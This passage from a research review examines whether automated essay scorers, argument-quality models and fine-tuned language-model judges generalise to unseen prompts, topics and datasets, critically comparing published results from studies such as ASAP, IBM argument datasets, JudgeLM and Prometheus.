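Without the part-of-speech network, the 86 features averaged a QWK of 0.640. They did better than the full scorer on both argumentative essay prompts, with 0.817 against 0.798 on computers and 0.648 against 0.628 on censorship. Adding the network improved scoring on the other six, most of all on essay prompt 8, where QWK rose from 0.499 to 0.640.

Ridley and colleagues also added the features to the better of the two word-based networks. This raised its average from 0.435 to 0.590, still below the 0.640 that the features reached alone. Including the words therefore made this network's scoring worse than using only the features, presumably because it had learned associations between words and grades that were wrong for the new essay prompt.

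*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. Its best scorer for unseen essay prompts was a support vector machine, while deep networks tended to overfit the training essay prompts. Deep networks were consistently better on essay prompts they had been trained on. The best scorer trained on the target essay prompt beat the best one trained on other essay prompts by 9% in QWK. The loss on a new essay prompt can therefore range from fairly small to very large, depending on the scorer.

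It is harder to tell which of the newer methods are real improvements. Later scorers, such as Li and Pan's *KAES*, add techniques for finding what essay prompts have in common, and each paper typically reports a small gain over the last. But the published figures are not always reliable enough to support such comparisons. *Towards Prompt Generalization* gives the 2020 scorer an average of 0.522 over all traits on essay prompt 2, while *Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives it 0.582. That difference of 0.06 is larger than the gap between the three strongest earlier methods in *Activations as Features*, which average 0.575, 0.592 and 0.597 over all essay prompts.

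Li and Ng (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits*, say there has been little analysis of what makes a leading scorer work on new essay prompts. They study how the scorer's components interact and test transductive learning, in which the scorer uses the ungraded essays it is about to score. They propose transductive learning for classrooms, where a teacher has new essays but no extra grades.

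### Correcting the grammar first

*Towards Prompt Generalization* first uses an existing model to correct the essay, then marks each change in the corrected text as a missing word, a replacement or an unnecessary word. Two networks with the same design process the original and corrected versions, both represented as parts of speech, and a further layer relates the two. The scorer then adds hand-made features and predicts a separate score for each trait.

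The fairest baseline is the same design given only the original essay. Compared with that baseline, correction raised average QWK across traits from 0.560 to 0.570. The gains were largest for language (0.019), narrativity (0.018), conventions (spelling and punctuation, 0.014) and sentence fluency (0.013). Content, organisation and word choice gained between 0.002 and 0.006, and QWK for the overall score did not improve.

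These effects are small. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.012 without correction and 0.014 with it, although each figure is an average of five runs. Correction lowered accuracy on three of the eight essay prompts, even though the paper describes the improvement as consistent across them. Combining correction with techniques from an earlier scorer gave better results, averaging 0.591 against 0.586 for the earlier scorer.

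The marks were essential. With the corrected text but no marks, average QWK was 0.554, slightly lower than with no correction. A likely reason is that many corrections, such as fixing a spelling mistake, don't change a word's part of speech, so they would not affect a network whose only input is parts of speech.

### Probes on a language model's activations

Chi and colleagues tested whether a language model not trained to grade essays already represents their quality. They gave the model an essay prompt, an essay and an instruction to evaluate the essay for a given trait, and recorded the model's activations at the last token. Language models have many attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the text. Llama-2-7B, one of the six models in the study, has 1,024. For each head, Chi and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to predict the grade from the head's activations,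 training it on essays from seven ASAP prompts and testing it on essays from the eighth.

The best model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 0.654 over the essay prompts. The six baselines ranged from 0.543 for the 2020 scorer to 0.597 for KAES. Even the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 0.622.

These results are too optimistic, because the researchers chose the best head by its accuracy on the test essays. Suppose 1,000 heads all had a true QWK of 0.60, and chance moved each measured value independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured value would be about 0.665. Real heads are not independent, so chance alone would inflate the result less than this. But some heads may also happen to suit a particular essay prompt, and a user without grades from that prompt would not know which ones. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not show their method to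 be better than the baselines.

A more flexible probe, a small neural network, did worse. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 0.654 to 0.554, and its score on essay prompt 2 fell from 0.679 to 0.378. The paper takes this as a sign that the model represents quality linearly. Alternatively, the flexible probe may have fitted peculiarities of the training essay prompts, as the word-based networks did. A test on familiar essay prompts would help distinguish these explanations, since overfitting to the training prompts should do less harm there.

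The study also found that more training data can make scoring worse. With Llama-2-7B, removing essay prompt 7 from the training data raised average QWK on four of the other seven essay prompts. It fell on the other three, by less than 0.1% on two and by 0.8% on the third. The largest gain was 5.8%, on essay prompt 8, which is surprising because essay prompts 7 and 8 are the only two narratives. Almost all of that gain came from two traits, conventions (up 23%) and content (up 14%), while QWK on the overall score fell slightly.

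If the raters of essay prompt 7 applied a different standard, training on that prompt would raise the joint error $\lambda$ in Ben-David's bound. Lee, Liang and Wu (2025), in *Composable Cross-prompt Essay Scoring by Merging Models*, report that training on every available essay prompt can make transfer worse. They train a separate model on each prompt and merge a selection of the models.

### A language model trained on two essay prompts

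The strongest evidence for transfer comes from outside ASAP. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* used Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model, fine-tuned on 480 TOEFL essays. The essays answered two prompts, one on whether cooperation matters more than it used to and one on whether to choose subjects by interest or career. The model received the full marking guide with every essay and learned to return only a score.

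The eight unseen essay prompts covered subjects such as advertising, car use and guided tours. Overall QWK on them was 0.702, and the share of correctly classified essays did not differ significantly between prompts (p = 0.29). The two prompts closest in theme to the training data had a higher QWK than the other six (0.716 against 0.698) but slightly lower exact agreement.

This is a good result for such narrow training data, but the distinction between "close" and "distant" essay prompts means little here. All ten prompts ask whether the writer agrees with a general statement and ask for reasons or examples, and none requires specialist knowledge. The author also judged closeness informally, counting a prompt on broad versus specialised study as close to the one on choosing subjects. If a scorer trained on opinion essays about careers also works on opinion essays about guided tours, that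 is weak evidence that it would work on technical arguments.

Similar accuracy on eight unseen essay prompts also doesn't rule out that the scorer would have done better if it had trained on them. The study cites other work in which models fine-tuned on 3,192 essays from the same collection reached 0.81 on the same scale when tested on the essay prompts they had trained on. The gap of about 0.11 could come from the unseen prompts, but the other models also had more than six times as many training essays.

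Another limitation is that the public version of the data gives only three score bands: low (1 to 2 points), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5). Giving 2.5 to an essay the raters scored 2.0 counts as an error, but the larger difference between 3.5 and a raters' score of 2.5 does not. Always answering "medium" would match the raters on 54% of the essays.

The bands may also hide differences in how harshly the scorer marks different essay prompts. On the prompt about guided tours, the scorer correctly placed 63% of high essays and 90% of medium ones. On the prompt about broad or specialised knowledge, it placed 79% of high essays and 82% of medium ones correctly. Harsher marking on guided tours would produce this pattern by pushing more high essays down and fewer medium ones up. These two effects largely cancel in the overall agreement, which was 77.3% for guided tours and 77.8% for knowledge.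 The high essays on guided tours may also have been closer to the bottom of their band, but checking this would require the raters' original scores.

The writer's first language made a larger difference than the essay prompt. Among essays in the high band, the scorer correctly placed 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. Within every band, it scored speakers of European languages an average of 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than speakers of East Asian languages. The number of training essays from each language group did not explain this. Checking only for topic shift would have missed this pattern, though the bands are too wide to rule out real differences in quality.

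### Which traits carry over

The published results look quite different from what the division into surface, structural and content cues suggests, which is that conventions and organisation should transfer better than content and relevance to the task. The table compares the 2020 scorer, the scorer with grammar correction and the Qwen3-8B probes, whose heads were the best on the test essays.

| Trait | Essay prompts with ratings | 2020 scorer | Grammar correction | Best probes |
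|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1–8 | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.709 |
| Content | 1–8 | 0.539 | 0.573 | 0.649 |
| Organisation | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 0.414 | 0.485 | 0.590 |
| Conventions | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 0.357 | 0.451 | 0.542 |
| Word choice | 1, 2, 8 | 0.531 | 0.580 | 0.665 |
| Sentence fluency | 1, 2, 8 | 0.536 | 0.586 | 0.669 |
| Relevance to the task | 3–6 | 0.570 | 0.582 | 0.688 |
| Language | 3–6 | 0.531 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
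| Narrativity | 3–6 | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.697 |

Agreement is lowest on conventions for all three scorers, and relevance to the task is near the top. But the traits were not all rated on the same essay prompts. Relevance, language and narrativity were rated only on essay prompts 3 to 6, which all ask for a response to a text, so the scorer is always trained on three similar tasks. For conventions and organisation, it has to generalise across arguments and narratives, and across two rating projects. The original ASAP data include trait scores only for essay prompts 7 and 8, and a later dataset, ASAP++, added them for the other six.

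Essay prompt 7 seems to cause much of the low QWK for conventions and organisation. Word choice and sentence fluency, which have ratings on essay prompts 1, 2 and 8 but not 7, mostly have a QWK at least 0.1 higher. Removing essay prompt 7 from training also improved the scoring of conventions on essay prompt 8 more than anything else. The low QWK for conventions may therefore reflect a different way of rating them on essay prompt 7, so it isn't good evidence that the skill of spotting errors fails to transfer.

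The 2020 scorer's high figure for relevance, 0.570, is also misleading. Its only inputs are parts of speech and general features such as length and sentiment. These don't distinguish an essay about computers from one about censorship, so the scorer can't be measuring whether an essay answers the question. It must be using other features that correlate with relevance, probably including length.

The probes may do something similar. When Chi and colleagues left the essay prompt out of Llama-2-7B's input, QWK fell from 0.658 to 0.436 for organisation but only from 0.669 to 0.619 for relevance, even though judging relevance would seem to require the prompt. This may be because a response to a text often reveals what the question was.

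If human raters score from a general impression of the essay, that would explain why such cues work for several traits at once. Chi and colleagues looked for the direction in which an attention head's activations change as scores on a trait rise. On five of the eight essay prompts, the directions for different traits were very similar, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in all three models. The researchers suggest that human raters often raise or lower several trait scores together instead of judging each trait independently.

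They also compared the direction for each trait across essay prompts, which is a more direct test of transfer. The directions for language and narrativity stayed similar, while those for traits such as content varied more, as expected if content depends on the topic. However, language and narrativity were rated only on the four similar tasks, while content was rated on all eight, so genre may explain part of the difference.

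The claim that automated scoring carries over to new prompts better for conventions and organisation than for content is based more on what these traits mean than on measured accuracy. No one has yet made a fair comparison, which would use the same essay prompts and the same raters for all the traits.

### Measuring writing or measuring reasoning

Hand-made features transfer well partly because they don't measure what an essay says, which is a serious objection to using them to judge anything beyond writing skill. Pupils answering essay prompt 1 had to persuade newspaper readers, yet the 86 features reached a QWK of 0.817 on it without measuring whether any reason supported any claim. That is close to 0.824, the best result from Uto's BERT scorer on any essay prompt it had trained on.

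The objection is old, because the field began with such features. Project Essay Grade, introduced in 1966, predicted grades from word count, sentence length and punctuation. According to Li and colleagues, later systems with more features agreed well with human raters on the kinds of essay prompts they had trained on but often struggled in other contexts and genres.

The features may work because pupils who reason well also tend to write longer and more varied essays. That may be enough for a school that only wants to predict its teachers' grades. But the scorer is then relying on a correlation that can fail when the writers change. For example, a pupil who knew how the scorer worked could add clauses and rare words without improving the argument.

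Scorers built on language models read the essay's words, so they at least have access to its argument. It is hard to tell from existing studies whether they grade that argument, because most of the studies use essays in which command of the language is a large part of the grade. Of the 65 studies of language-model scorers that Li and colleagues reviewed, 55 used language-learning tasks and only seven used essays from subjects such as physics, where raters also grade knowledge of the subject.

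Some newer scorers try to get closer to what raters look for. *TRATES* (Eltanbouly, Albatarni and Elsayed) has a language model turn the marking guide for each trait into questions about the essay, then uses the answers as features. But it combines these with general features of writing quality, so good agreement with raters would not by itself show that the scorer had assessed the reasoning. A more direct test would use pairs of essays on an unseen topic, matched in length and fluency, in which only one essay gives reasons that support its claim. A scorer that relied on general features of writing would pick the better essay about half the time.

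## Argument-quality models across topics and datasets

Argument-quality research is a more direct test than essay scoring of whether a model can identify good reasons. People rate short arguments on controversial questions, and models learn to predict those ratings. But datasets define "quality" differently, so testing a model on a new dataset often changes the standard as well as the topics.

### What the raters judge

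Fromm, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction*, compare four major datasets of sentence-length arguments:

| Dataset | Arguments | Topics | Source of the arguments | What raters judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwanRank (2015) | 5,375 | 4 | Debate websites | How easily a reader can interpret the argument |
| UKPConvArg (2016) | 1,052 | 32 | Debate websites | Which of two arguments is more convincing |
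| IBM 2019 | 5,300 | 11 | People asked to write arguments | Whether to recommend the argument for a speech |
| IBM 2020 | 30,497 | 71 | People asked to write arguments | Whether to recommend the argument for a speech |

An argument can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. "Flu vaccination should be mandatory because my horoscope recommends it" is easy to interpret but won't convince many people.

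IBM built its datasets for Project Debater, a system that debates people. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) describes the first dataset. Raters set aside their own opinion and said whether a friend preparing a speech should use the argument as it stood. An argument's score is the share of raters who said yes. Toledo and colleagues expected this question to penalise typos and clumsy phrasing, so the standard includes some writing skill.

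Argumentation theorists divide argument quality into three parts. Logical quality, or cogency, requires premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Rhetorical quality is how well the argument persuades its audience. Dialectical quality is how much it helps resolve the disagreement, including by dealing with objections. Suppose someone argues that a country should build nuclear reactors because its neighbour has run one for ten years without an accident. The premise is relevant but hardly sufficient, so the argument is logically weak. It may still persuade an audience, but it does little to resolve the dispute if the other side is mainly worried about waste.

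The recommendation question seems to measure persuasion more than logic. *Learning From Revisions* (Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth, 2021) reports that the creators of the IBM 2020 dataset compared its scores with 15 qualities from argument theory and found that the scores captured only two: effectiveness in persuading readers and "global relevance", which is how far an argument helps people reach agreement. A scorer could therefore predict these ratings well and still judge poorly whether a conclusion follows.

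### Rating one argument or comparing two

Raters can score arguments singly or choose the better of two. Scoring 100 arguments singly takes 100 judgements per rater, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. Comparisons give the rater a reference point, which should make each judgement easier.

Toledo and colleagues collected arguments of 8 to 36 words and had 15 to 17 people rate each argument or pair of arguments. Average agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was 0.10 on single arguments and 0.42 on pairs. This comparison overstates the advantage of pairs, because the researchers selected pairs whose single scores differed by at least 0.2, which excluded many of the hardest choices. They also kept the two arguments within 20% of each other in length, which makes length much less useful as a shortcut.

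The two methods mostly agreed. The argument with the higher single score won 75% of the comparisons, and 84% when the scores were more than 0.5 apart.

Average ratings can be informative even when individual raters often disagree. For 1,154 arguments, Toledo and colleagues split each argument's ratings into two groups of at least seven, and the averages of the two groups correlated at 0.53. The cleaned dataset has about 11 valid ratings per argument. The Spearman-Brown formula, which projects reliability from one number of ratings to another, gives roughly 0.65 for 11 ratings, so a perfect scorer would correlate with the average rating at about $\sqrt{0.65} \approx 0.80$. If a scorer reaches only 0.4 on this dataset, noise in the ratings therefore doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

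### Fifteen qualities on sixteen topics

In the leave-one-topic-out test by Wachsmuth and Werner, the text features together beat the average-score baseline on all 15 qualities, but the gain was significant on only 11. The four exceptions included the rhetorical qualities of clarity, credibility and emotional appeal. The largest gain was in judging whether the premises are sufficient for the conclusion, where the average error fell from 0.39 to 0.30 points on the three-point scale.

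Post length alone also reached 0.30, so this result may not show progress on logic. Length alone did at least as well as all the features together on 12 of the 15 qualities. Longer posts may contain more support for their conclusions, but a writer can also make a post longer without adding reasons.

Removing the length features from the full set barely changed the results. The scorer may still rely on length, because other features carry the same information. A count of spelling errors, for example, tends to rise with the number of words.

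Wachsmuth and Werner also found that the scorer was closer than one of the three experts to the experts' majority score on five qualities. This is less impressive than it sounds because most qualities have a majority score of 2, the middle of the scale, so a scorer can keep its average error low by rarely giving a 1 or a 3. On overall quality, all three experts were closer to the majority than the scorer was, although each expert's score had helped determine that majority.

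### Size, source and standard

Fromm and colleagues trained BERT on each of the four datasets and tested it on all four. They split each dataset by topic, so even a model tested on the dataset it came from was scoring unseen topics. The table gives the correlation with the human scores:

| Trained on | Tested on SwanRank | Tested on UKPConvArg | Tested on IBM 2019 | Tested on IBM 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
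| SwanRank | 0.475 | 0.189 | 0.171 | 0.080 |
| UKPConvArg | 0.425 | 0.190 | 0.152 | 0.030 |
| IBM 2019 | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.342 | 0.389 |
| IBM 2020 | 0.370 | 0.262 | 0.383 | 0.481 |

The size of the training set seems to matter. The model trained on IBM 2020 did better on IBM 2019 than the model trained on IBM 2019. Both datasets use the same question, but IBM 2020 has almost six times as many arguments and more than six times as many topics, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

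Fromm and colleagues conclude that models transfer much worse when the source of the arguments changes than when the notion of quality does. In the terms used for essays, the first change is mainly a response shift and the second mainly a standard shift. Their best evidence is a model trained on UKPConvArg, which measures the convincingness of arguments from debate websites. The model reached 0.425 on SwanRank, which also comes from debate websites but measures ease of interpretation, and was close to useless on IBM 2020, where the arguments were written on request.

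But whenever two of these datasets take their arguments from different sources, they also differ in the question used to label them, so the low correlations may come from the two differences combined. Sharing a source also does not always go with better results. SwanRank and IBM 2019 are almost the same size, and only SwanRank shares a source with UKPConvArg, yet the model trained on IBM 2019 did slightly better on UKPConvArg (0.233 against 0.189).

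Transfer also depends on its direction. The correlation was 0.370 for training on IBM 2020 and testing on SwanRank, but 0.080 for the reverse. The two datasets differ by the same amount in either direction, so that can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that SwanRank's 5,375 arguments cover only four topics, so a model trained on them can learn cues that work only on those topics. Having so few topics also makes SwanRank a weak test set, since results on it show accuracy on four topics at most.

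### Two versions of the same claim

Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth tried to separate quality from topic in a different way, by comparing versions of the same claim. They used Kialo, a debate website where users post claims and suggest edits to one another's claims, and moderators accept or reject the edits. From 1,628 debates they collected 124,312 claims with their revision histories. They paired each version of a claim with every later version, which gave 377,659 pairs, and assumed the later version was better. Two of the researchers checked this assumption on 315 pairs and found an improvement in 93%.

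If one argument about nuclear power is about cost and another is about accidents, a rater may prefer the one about the issue she cares about more. Two versions of one Kialo claim usually have the same topic, side and content, so she can't choose between them on that basis. A scorer that uses only the topic gives both versions the same score, so it does no better than guessing.

Skitalinskaya and colleagues trained several scorers to pick the later of two versions of a claim. The best used SBERT, a variant of BERT that represents a whole sentence as one vector. On consecutive versions, it was right 76.2% of the time when the data were split at random and 75.5% when it was tested on a debate category, such as politics, that was left out of training. Always choosing the longer version was right about 61% of the time in both tests, so the scorer learned more than length, and most of what it learned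 carried over to new subjects.

What it learned is less encouraging. Its accuracy varied widely with the kind of edit (these results include pairs several revisions apart):

| Kind of edit | Test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Added or corrected links | 3,660 | 89.3% |
| Corrected typos or grammar | 12,125 | 83.6% |
| Clarified the claim | 12,856 | 69.7% |
| Changed the claim's meaning | 232 | 57.3% |

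A typical correction replaces "insure" with "ensure". Other edits add a source, which is a real improvement in many cases. One of the researchers labelled which of the 15 theoretical qualities improved in each sampled pair, and added links were associated with better cogency and sufficiency. But when an edit adds a source, a scorer can often pick the better version by detecting a web address, without assessing either quality or whether the source supports the claim.

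Clarifications are harder because the scorer has to compare meanings. Edits that change a claim's meaning would come closest to testing soundness, but they are rare in the data, partly because the researchers removed pairs whose two versions were too dissimilar, to keep the content fixed. For example, a user might replace "nuclear power is safe because modern reactors look clean" with "nuclear power is safe because it causes fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal". This edit improves the reasoning by changing what the claim says, so the filter might well remove the pair.

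The researchers conclude that Kialo revisions mainly improve the form of a claim. The small loss on new categories is therefore good evidence that clarity, correctness and the habit of giving sources mean much the same across subjects, but only weak evidence about soundness.

### Language models without training on the task

A language model can compare arguments from instructions alone, so it needs no task-specific training examples from which it could learn one dataset's peculiarities. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 1,271 arguments about 20 topics. For each of 13,952 pairs, the model chose the argument that was logically, rhetorically or dialectically stronger, or called a tie. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, then turned these choices into a score for each argument.

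Llama-70B, with three rated pairs from the same topic in its instructions, had the highest correlation with scores derived from human choices, at 0.473 averaged over the three kinds of quality. Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.463 without any examples, so a model could do almost as well without seeing how people had rated the topic.

These results are hard to judge. Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so there is no measure of human agreement to serve as a ceiling for the models. Llama-70B made the same choice as the crowd worker on 52.9% of pairs, while always answering "the first argument" would have matched on about 47%. Ocampo and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for Llama-70B, which they call moderate. But they report 0.286 for random guessing, which should score about 0 on a chance-corrected measure, so their kappa values can't be interpreted in the usual way.

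Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B agreed with each other far more than either agreed with people, and their scores correlated at 0.83. The crowd's judgements may be noisy, or the two models may share a standard that differs from the crowd's. Several careful ratings per pair would help tell these explanations apart.

Llama-70B's correlations for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality were almost identical, at 0.474, 0.476 and 0.469. The model may judge all three equally well, but the same pattern would appear if both the model and the raters relied on one general impression. Essay raters seem to rely on a general impression in a similar way when they score separate traits.

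Broader tests also suggest that language models have difficulty assessing argument quality. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) turned 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks, including finding arguments in text, identifying their stance and assessing their quality. Given a few examples, GPT-4.1 had an average macro F1 of 0.477 on assessing quality, 0.560 on recognising patterns of reasoning such as fallacies, and 0.597 on finding arguments. Using larger models also improved quality assessment less than most other skills. These scores are only roughly comparable across skills, because F1 tends to be lower when a task has more possible labels. For some of the smaller models, quality assessment wasn't the weakest skill.

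Ajjour and colleagues then trained eight models on all the tasks except one from each skill. For quality, they left out rating arguments as low, medium or high on the corpus that Wachsmuth and Werner used. Four models did better after training on the other tasks than after training on this one. Macro F1 averaged 0.47 across all eight models after training on the other tasks and 0.48 after training on this one.

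However, that corpus started with only 320 posts, and a fifth of them makes a test set of about 60. In a set that small, a difference of 0.05 between two models can come from a handful of posts. The target task also had fewer than 200 posts to train on, so a model trained on them isn't hard to match. Most importantly, the test leaves out a task but not its topics, so the other datasets may contain plenty of arguments on the same controversies.

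### Ranking speeches and scoring them

Short arguments leave little room for structure or for answering objections. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on 631 opening speeches about 76 topics, with an average length of about 600 words. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it opened the case for its side. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older automated systems produced the rest, some by joining arguments that people had written.

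The strongest judges ranked the speeches much as people did. Some, including Qwen-72B, agreed with individual raters at least as well as those raters agreed with one another. But these judges gave lower scores than people did, especially to machine-made speeches. Qwen-72B gave the expert debaters an average of about 4, close to the human average. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points below the human average.

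Adding a fixed number of points to every score would not correct this, because a correction large enough for the GPT-2 speeches would push the expert speeches far above their human scores. How much the judge underrates a speech depends on who produced it, so checking its average score on a new topic isn't enough if the mix of writers can also change.

Mixing good and bad sources also makes the ranking easier. A judge that could only tell fluent expert speeches from clumsy automated ones would still agree with people to some extent, just as a scorer that recognises the topic can do well when topics differ in average grade. Ranking two expert speeches on the same motion is a harder test.

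Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. All five judges, including those from other model families, rated these above the experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so the result may reflect better debating or the judges' shared bias toward text written by language models. Their good agreement with human ratings on GPT-2 speeches can't show which, because GPT-4.1's text is so different from the text the judges were checked on.

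### Do models learn datasets or arguments?

One sceptical view is that these models learn the habits of a dataset's writers and raters, and little about what makes an argument good. There is some direct support for this in argument mining, the task of finding arguments in text. Feger and colleagues (2025), as cited by Ajjour and colleagues, combined several mining datasets and found that models generalised poorly from one to another. However, mining is a different task from judging quality, and the tests didn't include large language models.

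For quality, the models trained on debate websites fit the sceptical view, since they almost completely failed on IBM 2020. Training on several datasets gave a different result. When Fromm and colleagues trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, the correlations were close to those from training on the fourth dataset alone, or higher:

| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other three |
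|---|---|---|
| SwanRank | 0.475 | 0.491 |
| UKPConvArg | 0.190 | 0.233 |
| IBM 2019 | 0.342 | 0.384 |
| IBM 2020 | 0.481 | 0.465 |

If the models had learned only the peculiarities of their training data, the values in the last column should be much lower. Fromm and colleagues recommend combining all available datasets, even though these measure different kinds of quality.

Oddly, the model that had never trained on SwanRank did better on it than all three combined models that had, which reached between 0.420 and 0.458. IBM 2019 shows the same pattern. Extra data from the target dataset should rarely hurt this much, so either the datasets interfere with one another or differences of several hundredths are partly noise. These results are not enough to conclude that a scorer does better without training data from the setting where it will be used.

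Success on a new dataset doesn't guarantee success on new topics, either. Collections of arguments tend to cover the same popular controversies, so a new dataset may contain topics the model was trained on. The model may also be relying on a shortcut such as length. Longer arguments tend to get higher ratings in several collections, so a model that had learned only to rate them higher could perform almost as well on one collection as on another. IBM's limit of 36 words reduces this problem but still lets one argument be more than four times as long as another.

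The correlations are also low without any transfer. On IBM 2019, where a perfect scorer could reach about 0.80, the BERT model trained on that dataset reached 0.342 and the best of the other models reached 0.384. The BERT model missed most of what raters agree on even on its own dataset, so it had little accuracy to lose on a new one.

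## Fine-tuned language-model judges on unseen questions

Developers often fine-tune a judge because a small fine-tuned model can match a much larger model that is only given instructions. However, the fine-tuned judge may do worse on questions outside its training set.

### How a judge is fine-tuned

Each training example contains a question, two responses and a label marking the better response. The label can come from an answer key, human raters or a stronger model. The developer also needs examples of what the judge should write, usually reasons followed by a verdict. A stronger model, the teacher, supplies these by judging each pair several times. The developer then sorts the teacher's judgements into correct and incorrect ones by checking each verdict against the label.

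Supervised fine-tuning uses only the correct judgements. If $x$ is the question with its two responses and $y^+$ is a correct judgement, training reduces the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x),$$

where $P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ is the probability that the judge writes exactly that judgement. The judge learns to imitate the teacher's whole text, and most of that text is reasons.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses an incorrect judgement $y^-$. It compares the judge with a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $P_{\text{ref}}$:

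$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the correct judgement and halves that of the incorrect one, the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss also falls if both judgements become less likely, as long as the incorrect one's probability drops by a larger factor. Adding the supervised loss counteracts this by keeping the correct judgements likely.

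Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The supervised stage used pairs that the teacher, GPT-4o, had judged correctly. For pairs that GPT-4o judged wrongly or inconsistently, they sampled several judgements from the new judge and used DPO to favour the correct ones. On RewardBench, a public test for judges and reward models, accuracy was 87.7% after the supervised stage and 92.7% after DPO. The ordinary chat version of the same model reached 87.0%, so imitating correct judgements alone added very little.

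### Counting a verdict only if it survives a swap

Judges often favour a response because of its position. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained a judge on 3,500 examples and found that swapping the order of the two responses changed its verdict on 27% of test pairs. Adding a swapped copy of each training example reduced this to 21%.

Consistent accuracy accounts for this bias. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the better response both times. A judge that always picks the first response has an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a consistent accuracy of 0%, while one that guesses at random each time has a consistent accuracy of 25%. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, a general model, had an ordinary accuracy of 63.1% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, but a consistent accuracy of only 46.9%.

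### Early claims that judges generalise

JudgeLM learned from 100,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had judged. Zhu and colleagues claimed that it generalised to many new tasks and benchmarks. The largest version, with 33 billion parameters, agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of the pairs in their test set. The 5,000 questions in that set are new, but they come from the same 19 categories, such as law, health and coding, as the training questions.

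Their test on data from PandaLM, an earlier judge, is harder. It uses 999 pairs labelled by people, and 49% of the questions belong to categories missing from JudgeLM's data. JudgeLM-33B agreed with the human labels on 75.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for its teacher, GPT-4. However, many of the new categories are kinds of task, such as summarising or chat, rather than topics, and the 75.2% figure combines old and new categories. The lead over GPT-4 may also depend on which version was tested. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, measured 75.8% for a later version on the same test set.

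Huang and colleagues tested four fine-tuned judges on their own and one another's test sets. The first three columns give the percentage of correct verdicts, and the last gives the correlation with reference grades:

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
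| Prometheus-13B | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

They concluded that a fine-tuned judge is a classifier for one task and can't replace GPT-4 in general. But performance fell most when the format changed. Prometheus had learned to grade one response at a time, so to compare two responses it had to grade each and compare the grades. PandaLM and JudgeLM had learned from pairs and did badly at matching Prometheus's reference grades. Performance fell much less when the format stayed the same, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. These results are better evidence about changes of task and standard than about new subjects.

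Some of the failures would have occurred on familiar subjects too. Huang and colleagues tested judges on pairs in which the worse response was more fluent or longer. JudgeLM-7B chose correctly in 23% to 47% of pairs, depending on the set, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 chose correctly in 64% to 77%. JudgeLM seems to have used polish as a shortcut for judging quality.

To support the claim that these judges are just classifiers, Huang and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that outputs only a label, on JudgeLM's data. It reached 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, compared with 82.4% for a judge that generates text. Evidently a judge doesn't need to write reasons to do well on that test. But both models were tested on the kind of data they were trained on, so the comparison doesn't show whether either would fail on a new subject.

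### The shelf-life study

Singh and colleagues vary the distribution of either the questions or the responses while holding the other fixed, whereas the earlier tests changed both at once. Their mathematics questions come from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style problems. The other questions come from MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas, including law, psychology and philosophy.

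Nine language models each answered every question 20 times. The older, weaker group solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems in a single attempt, and the newer, stronger group solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contains one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, so a judge can't succeed by recognising which model usually does better. The researchers never trained a judge on responses from its own base model.

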